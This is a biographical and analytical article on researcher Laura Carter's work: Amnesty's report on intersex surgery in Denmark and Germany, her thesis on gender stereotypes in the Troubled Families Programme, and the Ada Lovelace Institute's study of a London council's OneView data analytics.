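# Laura Carter: research on data, gender and public services

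## Education, posts and work at Amnesty International

Dr Laura Carter is a British-trained human rights researcher who has studied how public bodies collect, share and analyse data about people. According to her profile at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, she worked there as a senior researcher and led its programme on how the public sector uses data and algorithms. The profile features her work on data analytics in local councils. She is sometimes called a "public attitudes researcher", meaning someone who surveys what people know, think and want, but the profile does not describe her that way.

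The Nuffield Foundation, a British funder of research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 with partners such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Society. The institute describes itself as independent, with a mission to make data and AI "work for people and society". According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)*, its objectives for 2025–28 include shaping the use of AI where it most affects people, with a focus on the public sector.

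### Early career

Carter took a BA in Mathematics at Cambridge and an MA in Gender Studies at SOAS, University of London. The profile has no years for either degree. Her doctoral thesis, *Machine-Readable Lives or 'Troubled Families'?* (Carter, 2023), describes a first job in 2010–11 at a London charity for people who had experienced domestic violence or homophobic hate crime. Clients could choose whether to engage with the charity, but if a child was at risk, staff had to report the situation to the council's children's services, which treated violence in the home as a risk factor. Some clients, most of them women, told her they felt they had to choose between what was best for their children and what was safest for themselves. The job was her first known contact with the services whose data systems she later studied.

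She then spent 2011 to 2019 at an international human rights organisation that she does not name in her thesis. In *Sex, gender, binaries and categories*, the slides of a talk at the Alan Turing Institute, Carter (2022) dates her post as researcher and adviser on sexual orientation and gender identity at Amnesty International from 2013 to 2019. A plausible guess is that she joined Amnesty in 2011 and moved into that post in 2013, which would fit both accounts.

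### *First, Do No Harm*

While Carter held the post, Amnesty investigated surgery on intersex children, whose genitals, gonads, hormones or chromosomes do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. It published its findings on Denmark and Germany in *First, Do No Harm* (2017), which credits no individual author. Speaking as Amnesty's researcher in the launch statement, *Denmark and Germany*, Carter objects to incisions with lifelong consequences, "all because of stereotypes about what a boy or girl should look like".

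Gender stereotyping means ascribing traits or roles to a person because of their gender. Under human rights law, it is a harm that states must act against. The central provision is Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW). Article 5(a) commits states to changing social and cultural patterns of conduct to eliminate prejudices and practices based on the inferiority or superiority of either sex or on "stereotyped roles for men and women". States must therefore do more than treat people equally under existing arrangements. They must act to eliminate such practices, even when well-meaning doctors carry them out.

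Amnesty found that early operations are commonly justified on three grounds: they assign the child to one of two sexes, they make penis-in-vagina intercourse possible from adolescence, and they spare the child bullying and psychological damage. It identified three assumptions behind these justifications: that gender is binary, that the child will grow up heterosexual, and that a child with an unusual body will suffer for it. It argued that evidence supports none of these assumptions, and that health institutions, as instruments of the state, share the state's duty to work against stereotypes. Staff at one Danish hospital gave a stereotyped reason for an operation to move the opening of the urethra, saying it was done "so that the boy can pee standing up".

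The argument has a gap, since Article 5 refers to men and women, and many intersex people object that neither category fits them. Amnesty filled it with a second source, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which interprets the ban on sex discrimination as covering stereotypes and expected roles as well as physiology.

The research ran from October 2015 to March 2017 and included four visits to Denmark and three to Germany. Amnesty interviewed:

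- 16 people with variations of sex characteristics;
- eight parents of children with such variations, three in Denmark and five in Germany;
- 31 medical and health professionals, 22 in Denmark and nine in Germany;
- 15 intersex activists from European countries, for context.

Researchers did not interview children. Amnesty's country split for the first group, eight in Denmark and 14 in Germany, adds up to 22, not 16, so at least one of those figures is wrong. The interviewees included activists, members of support groups and people with no affiliation. Interviews with such a group can show that a harm occurs and how it comes about, but not how common it is.

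The scale is also unclear from official statistics. Germany recorded 4,498 relevant diagnoses in children under ten in 2014, but 4,188 fell into one broad group that included undescended testicles and hypospadias, in which the urethra opens somewhere other than the tip of the penis. A German government working group estimated that the country had between 8,000 and 120,000 intersex people, depending on the definition.

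Amnesty accepted that some operations are urgent and necessary, but it was concerned about non-emergency, invasive and irreversible ones, and found evidence of several kinds in both countries. Surgeons reduced the visible size of the clitoris, at the risk of nerve damage, scarring and pain. They constructed or widened vaginas, sometimes over several operations. They removed the gonads of children under ten, who then need hormone treatment for life, and they repaired hypospadias when there was no emergency. Most of the interviewees who had undergone medical interventions reported lasting physical or mental difficulties. Many had been unable to get their medical records. Parents said they had received too little information to make an informed decision and too little psychological support afterwards.

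Weak rules were part of the explanation. Denmark had no specific national guidelines, so hospitals wrote their own. Aarhus University Hospital's 2008 guidelines called it "unthinkable" to wait until the patient could decide, although the hospital's doctors told Amnesty that the document was out of date and under review. In Germany, three medical societies and support groups drew up guidelines in 2016, but doctors were free to ignore them. Financial incentives also favoured surgery. One German endocrinologist said that a general consultation brought in €70, while four or five experts might spend three or four hours reaching a decision, and that surgeons earned money only by operating.

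Redress was also rare. Danish patients had to complain within five years of treatment, so the time limit expired long before someone operated on as a baby could act. Amnesty counted two successful private cases in Germany and none in Denmark.

Few studies compare adults who had early operations with intersex adults who did not. This is the weakest part of the medical case for surgery, but it is also a difficulty for critics of surgery. A team at Odense University Hospital told Amnesty that there was no evidence in favour of waiting either. The German AGS Parent and Patient Initiative, which represents people with a hormonal condition that can alter the genitals, said that many of its members were happy with their surgery and glad to have had it young. Its members see themselves as having a metabolic disorder and regard gender assignment as irrelevant to them.

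Amnesty argues that the lack of knowledge is a reason to delay operating on babies, because an operation can still be done later but cannot be undone. This is a good argument where delay does no medical harm, but it does less to settle cases where doctors and patients dispute whether delay is harmful. Amnesty recommended that both states postpone non-emergency surgery and hormone treatment until the child can take a meaningful part in the decision and give informed consent. It also asked for psychological support, training for medical staff, compensation, and explicit protection in anti-discrimination law.

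### The objection from StopIGM.org

Those recommendations did not call for a legal ban, and criticism came within two days of the launch. StopIGM.org is an intersex rights organisation, and the "IGM" in its name stands for "intersex genital mutilation". In *Amnesty Report fails Intersex Children and IGM Survivors*, its founders, Truffer and Bauer (2017), welcomed the attention but objected that Amnesty had turned the surgery into an issue of discrimination and healthcare. They considered it genital mutilation, a harmful practice and a form of torture or inhuman treatment. They also said that Amnesty had not adequately consulted survivors and their organisations.

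The remedy depends on how the problem is framed. If its root is a stereotype, training, protocols and better information are sensible responses. But if the problem is mutilation, leaving prevention to health ministries and healthcare providers means relying partly on the people responsible for the harm. Amnesty and StopIGM.org both cited Article 5 of CEDAW, Amnesty for its wording on stereotyped roles and StopIGM.org as a rule against harmful practices.

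Truffer and Bauer pointed to two UN findings that they said Amnesty had omitted. In 2016 the Committee against Torture told Denmark to take "legislative, administrative and other measures" to protect intersex children from unnecessary procedures. In March 2017 the CEDAW committee told Germany to prohibit such treatment explicitly in law. Amnesty had cited both documents, the first on compensation and the second in a footnote, but neither citation covered what the committees required on legislation. The criticism is stronger for Germany, where the committee explicitly asked for a prohibition, than for Denmark, which could arguably comply by administrative means.

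Amnesty replied the same day, 12 May 2017. It said it shared the goal of ending these surgeries but did not call for a ban, because it was not confident criminalisation would lead to the rights-based medical practice it wanted. It also said it had worked closely with intersex activists, four of whom spoke at the launch, and had never meant the report as a comprehensive legal overview. Pressed further, it wrote on 16 May that its wording might have caused confusion. It said it had no definitive position against criminalisation and did not oppose such laws, but was reluctant to recommend one without knowing what it would look like and what side effects it might have.

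The second reply is more persuasive, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a prohibition need not be criminal. Amnesty itself had described a German proposal to amend the Civil Code to require a court order for surgery on children's genitals or gonads, and worries about criminal law do not obviously apply to that. StopIGM.org welcomed the clarification on 31 May and asked when Amnesty would make it public.

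### Essex, the Turing and an ethics guide

Carter began a PhD in Human Rights Research Methods at the University of Essex while still at Amnesty. According to her thesis, she studied part-time in 2018 and 2019 and full-time from January 2020. She belonged to the university's Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project, which the UK's Economic and Social Research Council funded. Internet Policy Review's undated biography, *Laura Carter*, describes her as a doctoral student who also works for Amnesty, so it probably dates from the part-time years. She continued to study stereotyping, now in public sector data. In the 2022 talk, Carter quoted Article 5(a) and asked whether the categories in a dataset can themselves be stereotypes.

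The slides also give the dates of two shorter posts. From January to September 2020 she was an enrichment student (a visiting doctoral researcher) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. From September to December 2020 she was a fellow of Open Life Science, a mentoring programme for people who run open research projects.

Her project there, with Ismael Kherroubi Garcia and Sophia Batchelor, was an ethics guide for The Turing Way, a data science handbook that volunteers write in the open. The three wanted to help data scientists consider ethics throughout a project instead of only at the start, and to make it easier for the public to take part in science. *Project Report*, their closing account, lists their targets: a first version of the guide, ten contributors and two writing sessions streamed live on Twitch.

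Eight people worked on chapters at a collective writing event in November, and 17 joined the project's discussion channel. By the end, Kherroubi Garcia and colleagues had several well-developed draft chapters and a number of longer outlines, but no complete draft. Technical problems stopped the streaming. Much of the early effort went into fitting the guide into the existing handbook, and into Batchelor teaching the other two to use GitHub, the software platform the contributors work on.

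### The post at the institute

Carter joined the Ada Lovelace Institute as she was finishing her doctorate. Her first title there was Senior Researcher on Public Sector Algorithms. According to the institute's *Public sector use of data and algorithms*, the programme she came to lead aims to make government use of such systems more visible, encourage informed scrutiny, and try out ways of improving transparency, public participation and accountability. The institute gives an example of what can go wrong: the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used for A-level results in 2020, which set off protests. Carter was also project lead for a study of how councils use data, according to the institute's *Data analytics in local government*.

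Carter probably started at the Ada Lovelace Institute between the summer of 2022 and February 2023, and had probably left by 22 November 2024. Her slides of 17 June 2022 do not list the post. Her thesis, dated April 2023, thanks colleagues at the institute and describes her role there, citing the institute's website, which she last checked on 22 February 2023. A copy of her profile archived on 22 November 2024 uses the past tense. The main publication of her project, the institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024), came out in July 2024, but she may have left before then, since reports often appear after their researchers have moved on. No exact dates or later position have been found.

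## Doctoral research: gender and family categories in public data

Carter's thesis distinguishes classification, which divides the world into segments, from categorisation, which names them. Both are part of deciding what to record about people, which has to happen before anyone can analyse the data. She takes her definition of classification from the scholars Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. In their account, an ideal system sorts by consistent principles, covers everything, and puts each thing in exactly one place, though few if any real systems meet this standard.

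For example, in her 2022 talk, Carter listed people whom the UK's 1911 census was not designed to include, among them Cantonese speakers, households headed by women, gay and lesbian couples, unmarried women with children, stateless people and people who did not know their own age. The form also listed only four kinds of disability. Many of these people presumably appear in the returns anyway, but with answers that did not fit or with parts of their lives missing.

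The census has asked about sex since 1801, with two possible answers. Classification here means dividing the population into two groups, and categorisation means labelling them "male" and "female". Changing the labels would not help someone who belongs in neither group, such as the intersex people who object to both. The question is also ambiguous for people who can answer it. Carter pointed out that "sex" and "gender" may refer to a marker on official documents, the body, how someone dresses and behaves, or their own sense of who they are. For some people these differ, so the right answer depends on which one the form means.

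The 2021 census in England and Wales dealt with part of this. Its guidance specified sex as recorded on legal or official documents, and a new voluntary question asked whether people's gender identity was the same as their sex assigned at birth, with space to write in an answer. These changes made the sex question clearer, but it still had only two answers.

### Whose lives a model assumes

Early in the pandemic, Carter made a similar argument about policy in *Imperfect Models of the World* (2020). Every model simplifies, whether it is a computer simulation or an official's rough idea of how people live. She argued that choosing what to leave out is political, because a policy built on a model will work worst for the people missing from that model.

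One of her examples is Panama's curfew, which aimed to reduce the number of people in public by allowing women out on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and men only on other days. The rule relied on officers being able to tell someone's gender by looking, and on appearance always matching official documents. For trans Panamanians it often did not, since changing the marker on their documents required costly surgery. One trans woman was held for three hours on a Wednesday, even though she was also exempt from the curfew as a health volunteer. The government took more than five weeks to acknowledge the discrimination and issue instructions to the security forces.

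Carter recommended that policymakers state their assumptions and start with the people a policy is most likely to hurt. Her case is strong here because the faulty assumption led directly to a documented detention. Her later work on British data systems has no equally direct evidence.

### *Prescripted living*

Carter's (2021) first premise in *Prescripted living* is that the British benefits system has historically favoured people who fit gender stereotypes. The National Insurance Act of 1946 made insurance against loss of wages compulsory for men and single women. Married women did not join automatically, received lower benefits, and lost credit for contributions they had made before marriage. The policy was based on the assumption that their husbands would always support them.

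Later rules treated women more as individuals, and from 1988 couples could choose which partner claimed certain benefits. But Universal Credit, which combines several older benefits, assesses the household's means and pays the money into a single account. Carter argues that this risks making women dependent on their male partners again.

Her second premise is that governments increasingly use surveillance and conditions to decide who deserves support. She uses "surveillance" to mean close attention to people's personal details, with the aim of influencing or managing them. From the 1980s, governments made benefits depend on behaviour as well as need. Unemployed people, for example, had to keep job-search diaries and could lose money if they did not comply. By 2017 Chichester District Council was sorting benefit claims into low, medium and high risk, and making extra checks on the high-risk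 ones. It used software from Xantura, which also made OneView, the system in Carter's later council study.

Carter concludes from these premises that stereotyping and surveillance reinforce each other. A stereotype describes how women supposedly live and also sets a standard for how they should live. Surveillance identifies those who do not meet the standard, and the threat of losing money pushes them to conform. Those who still do not conform face more checks.

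In the 1950s and 1960s, the National Assistance Board, which supported people who did not qualify for National Insurance, refused assistance to women who were living with a man as a couple, whether or not they were married. Only marriage gave a woman a legal right to the man's support, so an unmarried woman could lose her benefit because of income she might never receive.

To enforce the rule, the board's investigators tried to prove that the two had a sexual relationship. They paid particular attention to women with male lodgers and to West Indian women, whom they thought especially likely to be living with a man. This gave women a reason to turn away male lodgers even when they needed the rent.

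This example supports the whole argument, because the rule contained the stereotype and was enforced through surveillance. The evidence is thinner for modern data systems, where Carter describes a plausible mechanism but no measured effect. The Chichester case shows that software can decide who gets extra checks, but she gives no evidence that gender affected the risk scores.

### The thesis and its evidence

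In her thesis, Carter examined how far one programme's collection and sharing of data supported norms about "good" families and gendered stereotypes of the people in them, and whether this violated international human rights law. Her supervisors were Professors Lorna McGregor and Róisín Ryan-Flood.

She had hoped to interview families whose data was used by councils. Even before the Covid-19 pandemic, she doubted that a doctoral project could give them enough support, and the pandemic led her to drop the plan. Instead, between January and May 2021, she held 18 remote interviews with people who worked, or had worked, with data in children's social care. Seven were local authority workers, nine were from civil society organisations and two were academics. The local authority group included former social workers and a doctor who led on safeguarding.

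The interviews helped her choose the programme and understand its setting. Her main evidence came from government documents, chiefly four chapters of programme guidance for 2021–22, a 2020 annex on data sharing and a 2019 evaluation. She obtained one further annex through a freedom of information request.

The Troubled Families Programme began in 2012, partly in response to the riots in English cities the year before. The government said that 120,000 "troubled" families cost taxpayers £9 billion a year. Councils were to give each family a keyworker, who would coordinate help from different services. A second phase from 2015 aimed to reach 400,000 families. In 2021 the government renamed the programme Supporting Families, but Carter found the entry criteria largely unchanged. Under the 2021–22 guidance, a family needed a dependent child or an expectant parent, and at least two of these six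 problems:

- a parent or child involved in crime or anti-social behaviour;
- a child not attending school regularly;
- a child who needed additional support;
- worklessness, homelessness or financial difficulty, or a risk of them;
- domestic abuse;
- a parent or child with health needs.

### How the funding encouraged data sharing

The programme paid councils by results, at first up to £4,000 per family. To claim the money, a council had to find families who met the criteria and then show that their lives had improved. The evidence was spread across the records of schools, the police, housing departments and benefit offices, so councils could earn income by matching these records. Deep budget cuts also made the money harder to turn down.

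The Digital Economy Act 2017 then made sharing easier by letting public bodies share personal information to identify and help households with "multiple disadvantages". The programme's 2020 guidance told councils to share data unless they had "very strong reasons not to". In 2021 the government warned local partnerships that they could expect a challenge if they did not use the new power where appropriate.

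By 2021–22, better data had become an aim in itself. That year's guidance asked council chief executives to commit to "milestones of data maturity". At a minimum, councils were to obtain regular feeds of data about named individuals from crime and education services. They were also to work towards agreements covering health, housing, homelessness and council tax exemptions.

A separate fund offered £7.9 million over two years for local data projects. Carter points out that councils could get money for data systems up front, but had to show that their help for families worked before they could claim for it.

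This is the best-documented part of the thesis, because the rules set out the incentives. Councils generally built more modest systems. Manchester bought a data-matching system from IBM, and Bristol used programme money to develop predictive analytics, but these were exceptions. By 2020, 47% of councils were on the second of the programme's six levels of data maturity, with basic matching software and some manual entry, and 2% worked entirely by hand. Staff in a 2018 evaluation said that shared data helped them find families early and monitor progress, though the councils studied mostly shared it manually or through case management software. Carter reasonably concludes that the case for the most advanced systems was unproven, but the same evaluation suggests that simpler sharing was useful.

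### How a family became a household

The guidance called for a "whole family" approach but did not say who belonged to a family. Carter found that 39 of its 42 detailed indicators described one person, such as a child excluded from school or an adult on out-of-work benefits. Before a council could count two such people towards one family's total, it had to decide that they belonged to the same family.

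Data systems had no simple way to do this. England has no household register, and council datasets share no single identifier for each person. A common solution was to count people who shared an address as a family. A researcher told Carter about a council data platform, then in development, that worked this way. It had missed someone the social worker considered important to the family, because that person lived elsewhere.

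Treating everyone at an address as family can also be a mistake, since unrelated people often share a home. An academic who used addresses in research gave the example of a household with a three-year-old, a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old. Their ages do not show whether the 20-year-old is the child's parent, the child's sibling or a lodger.

Analysts at the research organisation What Works for Children's Social Care also simplified sibling groups. In one council's data, some children belonged to more than one group, so the analysts merged any groups that had a child in common. Suppose a girl has a half-brother through her mother and another through her father. The merged data would count the two boys as siblings, even if they had never met. Carter describes this as treating family as a transitive relation, in which A is always linked to C if both are linked to B, though this is often not true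 of real families.

Law and social work usually define family more flexibly, by reasoning outwards from a typical case. A shared address is a yes-or-no test, which is easier for a computer to apply but loses information. The thesis shows that this test replaced the more flexible definition in several places, but not how many councils used it to select families for the programme or how often a social worker corrected the result.

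### The model family

Carter argues that these rules, together with Universal Credit, favoured stable families in which two parents lived together, preferably a man and a woman, with the man in work and the woman looking after the children. The further a family was from this model, she argues, the more likely it was to be labelled "troubled".

The emphasis on work comes directly from the programme. A council could claim a successful result when a family made significant and sustained progress on all its problems, or when one adult moved into continuous employment, even if nothing else had improved. For a Universal Credit claimant, continuous employment meant earning above a set threshold for 26 of the previous 30 weeks.

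Carter gives the example of a couple on Universal Credit in which the man controls the woman's money. They could enter the programme because of worklessness and domestic abuse. If he then found steady work, the council could record a success while the abuse continued. The rules as written allow this, and it is her most persuasive example, although she does not show that any council did this.

The gender roles come mostly from outside the programme. Couples on Universal Credit had to name a "lead carer" for their children. Because men tend to earn more, Carter argues, couples had a financial reason to choose the mother. The single payment could also leave her dependent on her partner. Officials could split the payment, but they had done so only 115 times across the UK by February 2020. Carter estimated that about 220,000 women were both claiming Universal Credit and experiencing domestic abuse.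 Many of those women would have been single claimants with no payment to split, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The preference for stability comes partly from the data. An address-based system works best when people stay in one place, but poorer households move and change more often. Infrequent updates could leave a council with outdated information about who lived together.

The argument is weaker on other points. Lone parenthood is not one of the six entry criteria, and a married couple would qualify if their child was truanting and the father was unemployed. Lone mothers were more likely to meet the criteria if they were more likely to be out of work or on benefits, but that effect is indirect and the thesis does not measure it.

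Lone mothers on Universal Credit also had to work or look for work once their youngest child turned three, and the programme counted a mother's job as a success. This does not fit easily with a stereotype of women as full-time carers. Carter explains it by arguing that the system expected families to support themselves, so a mother could depend on a male partner if she had one but otherwise had to earn. Self-reliance therefore describes the norm better than the male breadwinner does, at least for lone parents.

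The evidence is thinnest on how the programme treated same-sex couples. Since the Civil Partnership Act 2004, benefit rules have treated cohabiting same-sex couples as couples. Carter argues that official acceptance extended mainly to couples who were stable and self-reliant. One former social worker told Carter she had never worked with parents in a same-sex relationship and was not sure how different it would have been.

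### The argument under CEDAW Article 5

The UK has not incorporated CEDAW into domestic law, so Carter relies on how the UN committee that monitors the convention interprets it. The committee has criticised the stereotyping of women as primary carers and men as breadwinners. It also says that states must deal with stereotypes in laws and institutions as well as in individual behaviour. Carter argues that if government policy rewards families for keeping to these roles, the state is giving the stereotype official force, and Article 5 obliges it to respond.

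She concludes only that the stereotyping "may" amount to a violation, and asks the government to at least ensure that future evaluations examine the programme's reliance on gender stereotypes. She also sees practical value in naming the model family as a stereotype, because the committee's decisions have depended largely on whether complainants identified the stereotype themselves.

Documents are better evidence for this legal claim than for a claim about harm, because a policy's rules often show the assumptions behind it. But this programme's guidance was gender-neutral, so the legal claim depends on how the programme worked in practice alongside Universal Credit, unequal pay and social workers' expectations of mothers. The thesis has little evidence of that. Its evidence justifies the review that Carter asks for, but not a finding that the UK broke the convention.

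Carter acknowledges that she did not watch council staff use the software, examine the software itself, or study the experiences of families in the programme. She says that the thesis cannot document practical harms or show on its own that data sharing generally violates human rights, and she suggests ethnographic research with the people affected. Council case records would also show how often address matching put the wrong people together, whether staff noticed, and whether the mistake changed the help a family received.

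According to Carter, the government's own evaluation found that the programme had no effect on the proportion of children in need of help, but estimated that it produced £2.28 in economic benefits for every £1 spent. Neither result shows whether the programme treated some kinds of family worse than others. Carter's account ends in early 2023, so it does not cover how England supports families in 2026.

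## The Barking and Dagenham study for the Ada Lovelace Institute

Carter wrote *Critical analytics?*, the institute's report on how one London council used data about its residents, but she did not do the fieldwork. Imogen Parker, Renate Samson and Octavia Reeve contributed significantly to the report. Tom Walker and Jenny Brennan, both former institute staff, carried out the research in 2020 with Dan Artus, an independent consultant. Walker also did the first analysis. The findings and recommendations are therefore the institute's, and it is not known which of them came from Carter.

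The London Borough of Barking and Dagenham has about 218,900 residents and ranked as London's most deprived borough in 2019. Its leaders wanted to deal with problems such as debt and homelessness before they became crises. In December 2018 the council approved the purchase of OneView, a data analytics system developed by Xantura, a subcontractor to the consultancy EY. The four-year contract was worth £1.025 million. About a year later the council invited the Ada Lovelace Institute to study its use of data. The institute took no money from the council or the companies. The council could comment on the report, but the institute kept editorial control.

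### How OneView worked

Data analytics covers matching, summarising and modelling data. Predictive analytics is the part that applies statistical models to past and current data to estimate what may happen to a person or group. OneView did all of this with records from five areas: adult social care, children's social care, housing, revenue and benefits, and education. The researchers saw 49 data-sharing agreements covering 1,418 items of data, from tenancies to social workers' case notes, though the council did not hold every item for every resident.

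Two data scientists at the council extracted and cleaned the records, and removed restricted details such as the addresses of domestic violence refuges. OneView then matched names, addresses and dates of birth across the files and replaced them with a code that only the council could turn back into a name. Next, the software searched case notes for keywords and for positive or negative language, to pick out risk factors such as debt or domestic violence. Its models combined these with other data, such as how much council tax a household owed.

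The researchers concentrated on three outputs:

- **Case summaries** were computer-generated texts about a person or family. In children's social care they covered causes for concern, past and wider risks, the family's circumstances, and what help might work.
- **Predictive alerts** were emails telling a frontline team that a model considered someone at risk of a particular event, such as becoming homeless or going into hospital.
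- **Covid-19 case management** grouped residents by risk factors, so that staff could decide whom to contact first.

In an invented example, a mother rents a council flat and is behind with her council tax, and a school has just excluded her 13-year-old son. Three departments each hold one of these facts, and children's social care does not know the family. OneView matches the records and treats mother and son as one household. A model then estimates how likely the boy is to need a statutory intervention, such as a child protection plan, within nine months. The council's rules for this type of alert required a probability above 80% and a triggering event, such as a school exclusion.

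The boy meets both conditions, so the Early Help team, which supports families before their problems become that serious, receives an email with a link to his case summary. The worker who opens the summary does not see the probability, because the council did not want a score to influence decisions. She checks whether a colleague already knows the family and then calls the mother, who has not asked for help. If the mother was also on the NHS list of people at high risk from Covid-19, the separate Covid-19 tool might count her illness and debt as two risk factors and rank her above a neighbour with one.

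An internal council document from July 2020 noted that OneView did not always match households accurately, especially in hostels and shared houses. Carter's thesis describes the same problem in the Troubled Families Programme. In the invented case, a wrong match could put a stranger's debts into the boy's summary.

### How the researchers studied it

The fieldwork ran from mid-May to mid-September 2020, entirely online because of the pandemic. The researchers interviewed 72 people individually, some of them more than once, for a total of 97 interviews:

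- 29 with technical staff;
- 22 with frontline staff;
- 21 with senior leaders;
- 14 with policy and strategy staff;
- 11 with others, including councillors, suppliers and partner organisations.

The researchers also held five group interviews, observed 14 online meetings, read internal documents, and asked seven people to demonstrate the systems on screen. They found some interviewees through other interviewees and approached others whose names appeared in documents or meetings. This is a good way to trace how a system works inside an organisation, but it does not produce a representative sample. The report's references to "most frontline staff" are based on only 22 frontline interviews.

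The council had launched the models for children's social care in September 2019 and paused them in January 2020, before the fieldwork began. It paused the homelessness and hospital models in April. Staff were therefore judging the alerts on a few months' use and some later tests.

### Why staff valued one tool and doubted the others

Early in the pandemic, the council had a list of more than 8,000 residents who might need support while they isolated. The Covid-19 tool covered the risks of illness from the virus, harm from isolation, and knock-on effects such as money problems. It ranked people by how many risk factors they had. Staff understood this method and could explain to residents why they were calling.

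Most frontline staff interviewed did not accept the summaries and alerts for children's social care. Almost all the council interviewees said they did not know how the system defined its risk factors. In one case, OneView predicted that a family would move up from "child in need" to the more serious "child protection" level. The worker had been preparing to close the case and could not find the reason for the prediction in the summary. Another summary did not mention domestic violence, although social workers were considering it as a key risk.

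The summaries were more useful to Early Help staff, who often started with little information, than to social workers who already knew a family well. Many frontline workers liked being able to see council tax debt, because parents tended not to mention it until they faced eviction or a visit from bailiffs. Others thought a social worker dealing with a child protection case did not necessarily need to know about a family's debts.

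Staff also disagreed about what made an alert correct. One test was supposed to identify 33 families who were at risk but unknown to services. The team stopped after nine because frontline workers said they already knew all of them. The team running OneView insisted that the nine were correct. Seven had received support in the past but no longer did, and the team counted such families as unknown.

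According to the council's own figures, 88% of the alerts that the model would have produced in a check on data from January 2019 concerned cases that later escalated to the council's care. This percentage does not include at-risk children for whom the model would have produced no alert. In September 2020 the research organisation What Works for Children's Social Care published results from models it had built with four councils. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of the children they flagged were false alarms. Private suppliers responded that their systems used a wider range of data. The institute did not test OneView's accuracy.

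The institute concluded that the Covid-19 tool succeeded because it had a clear purpose and visible risk factors. This is plausible, but the tools also differed in the consequences of a mistake. A mistake on the Covid-19 list usually meant an unnecessary offer of help, while a mistake about child protection could bring an unwanted investigation. Social workers might reasonably distrust predictions about child protection even if they knew exactly how the model worked.

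### The six insights and the recommendations

Two of the report's six insights come from this comparison: frontline workers are unlikely to rely on outputs when the reasoning behind them is unclear, and outputs they can understand may help them. The other four concern how councils introduce such systems.

First, councils should define success before they start using a system. Barking and Dagenham had a savings target of £1.2 million by the third year, but no measure of whether residents were better off. Its estimates of staff time also varied widely. In December 2019 it expected the time spent gathering information and writing notes to fall from 6 hours to 5.4 hours per case, a saving of 10%. In a document from February 2020, the promised reduction in effort on case notes and applications was 40%. Neither estimate came with an explanation. The researchers found no evidence at that stage that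 the summaries or predictions had improved outcomes for residents.

Councils also need better guidance on equality and data protection law. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination based on nine protected characteristics, including sex and race. UK data protection law gives extra protection to "special category" data, such as health and ethnic origin. The two lists overlap but create different duties, and the council's documents risked confusing them. The report also wrongly lists gender as special category data.

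Some interviewees thought the council had dealt with bias by leaving characteristics such as ethnicity out of its models. The council had warned against this assumption in its own data protection assessment. Other data can reflect the same inequalities. One interviewee pointed out that a model using police stop-and-search records would still be biased even if race were removed. A council may also need to record ethnicity or sex to check whether a system treats groups differently.

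Data analytics changes frontline work, so councils should evaluate both the software and its effects on staff and residents. Interviewees worried that residents would lose trust in a social worker who knew things they had not told her. They said consent forms did not explicitly mention OneView or predictive analytics.

The last insight is about ethics. Some staff thought ethical use meant having good intentions, while others thought it meant complying with data protection rules or improving residents' lives. When the researchers asked whether OneView could harm anyone, several said they had never thought about it.

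The institute recommended that councils:

- agree measures of success with the staff and residents a system will affect;
- carry out equality impact assessments;
- explain what data a system uses and why;
- train staff in ethical principles they can apply;
- secure access to the underlying model and data when they buy a system;
- publish an algorithmic transparency record, a standard public description of a tool and its use.

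The study recommended that the equality and data protection regulators work together on clearer guidance, and that the government make transparency records compulsory for councils. It also recommended that the Crown Commercial Service, which helps public bodies buy goods and services, write model contract clauses and pilot a standard way for councils to assess a system's likely harms before buying it. Its recommendations for suppliers were to allow audits and independent evaluation in real use, involve frontline workers and residents in design, and give both groups a way to report errors.

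Most of these recommendations do not depend on the details of OneView, so they remain more relevant than the findings about the software. The study identified problems but did not test solutions, so it cannot show which recommendations would work or what they would cost.

### The limits of the study and the council's reply

The study's most important limitation is that the researchers did not assess effects on residents, so they could establish that social workers distrusted the alerts but not whether the alerts helped or harmed anyone. They also studied only one council, an unusually ambitious one, during a lockdown and while it was still changing an early version of the system.

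A later survey suggests that other councils had some of the same problems as Barking and Dagenham. In the Local Government Association's *Local government data capacity and capability*, carried out in late 2024, fewer than half of respondents (44%) said their organisation had evaluated a data project in the previous five years or so, and 42% said their teams could only occasionally get data easily from suppliers' systems in the format they needed. Only 96 English councils and combined authorities replied, a response rate of 30%, so these figures are a rough guide.

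In October 2023, three years after the fieldwork, EY and Xantura withdrew their consent to take part, including on behalf of their employees. The Ada Lovelace Institute removed their quotes and the analysis based on them, including material on how the system worked, how the companies handled bias, and early plans for evaluation. Xantura staff had told the researchers more about the risk factors than the institute could publish, so readers cannot judge how good the company's explanations were. The withdrawal does not affect the finding that council staff did not understand the risk factors, because that finding came from the council staff themselves.

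The report came out in July 2024, almost four years after the fieldwork. In its foreword, the council's chief executive, Fiona Taylor, wrote that the council had since bought the platform again using a different method and revised its business case, so the documents on procurement, ethics and data governance were out of date. She said that case summaries saved hundreds of hours of staff time each month, and that OneView had automated much of the data matching for Supporting Families, the renamed Troubled Families Programme. She added that during the pandemic it had helped the council find thousands of residents at risk weeks before central government and health services shared their data, "potentially saving countless lives".

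Taylor gave no evaluation to support these claims, and the one about lives would be very hard to check. But she agreed with the frontline staff that the council's experience so far had centred on better data sharing, and she described more advanced analytics as something for the future.

She disagreed with the institute about planning, arguing that councils should avoid specifying too much in advance because nobody at Barking and Dagenham had foreseen the pandemic, yet the data system proved useful when it came. This is a fair objection to fixing every use at the start, but a less convincing reason to begin a new use without deciding how to judge it. The Covid-19 tool had a clear purpose from the beginning.

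### Transparency records since the report

The government had acted on part of the recommendation about transparency records before the report appeared. On 6 February 2024 it made them mandatory for all government departments and said it intended to extend the requirement to the broader public sector over time, according to a UK government policy paper. Such records could help raise public awareness, which is low. The institute noted that only 19% of people knew about the use of AI to assess eligibility for welfare benefits.

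Progress has been mostly in central government. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, the requirement took effect for departments and their associated public bodies in 2025, and 125 records had been published by spring 2026. The requirement still doesn't apply to councils, but the Open Government Partnership, an international organisation, notes that some English councils submit records anyway. One is Sutton in London, which Computer Weekly visited to see how it used technology to help people live independently for longer.

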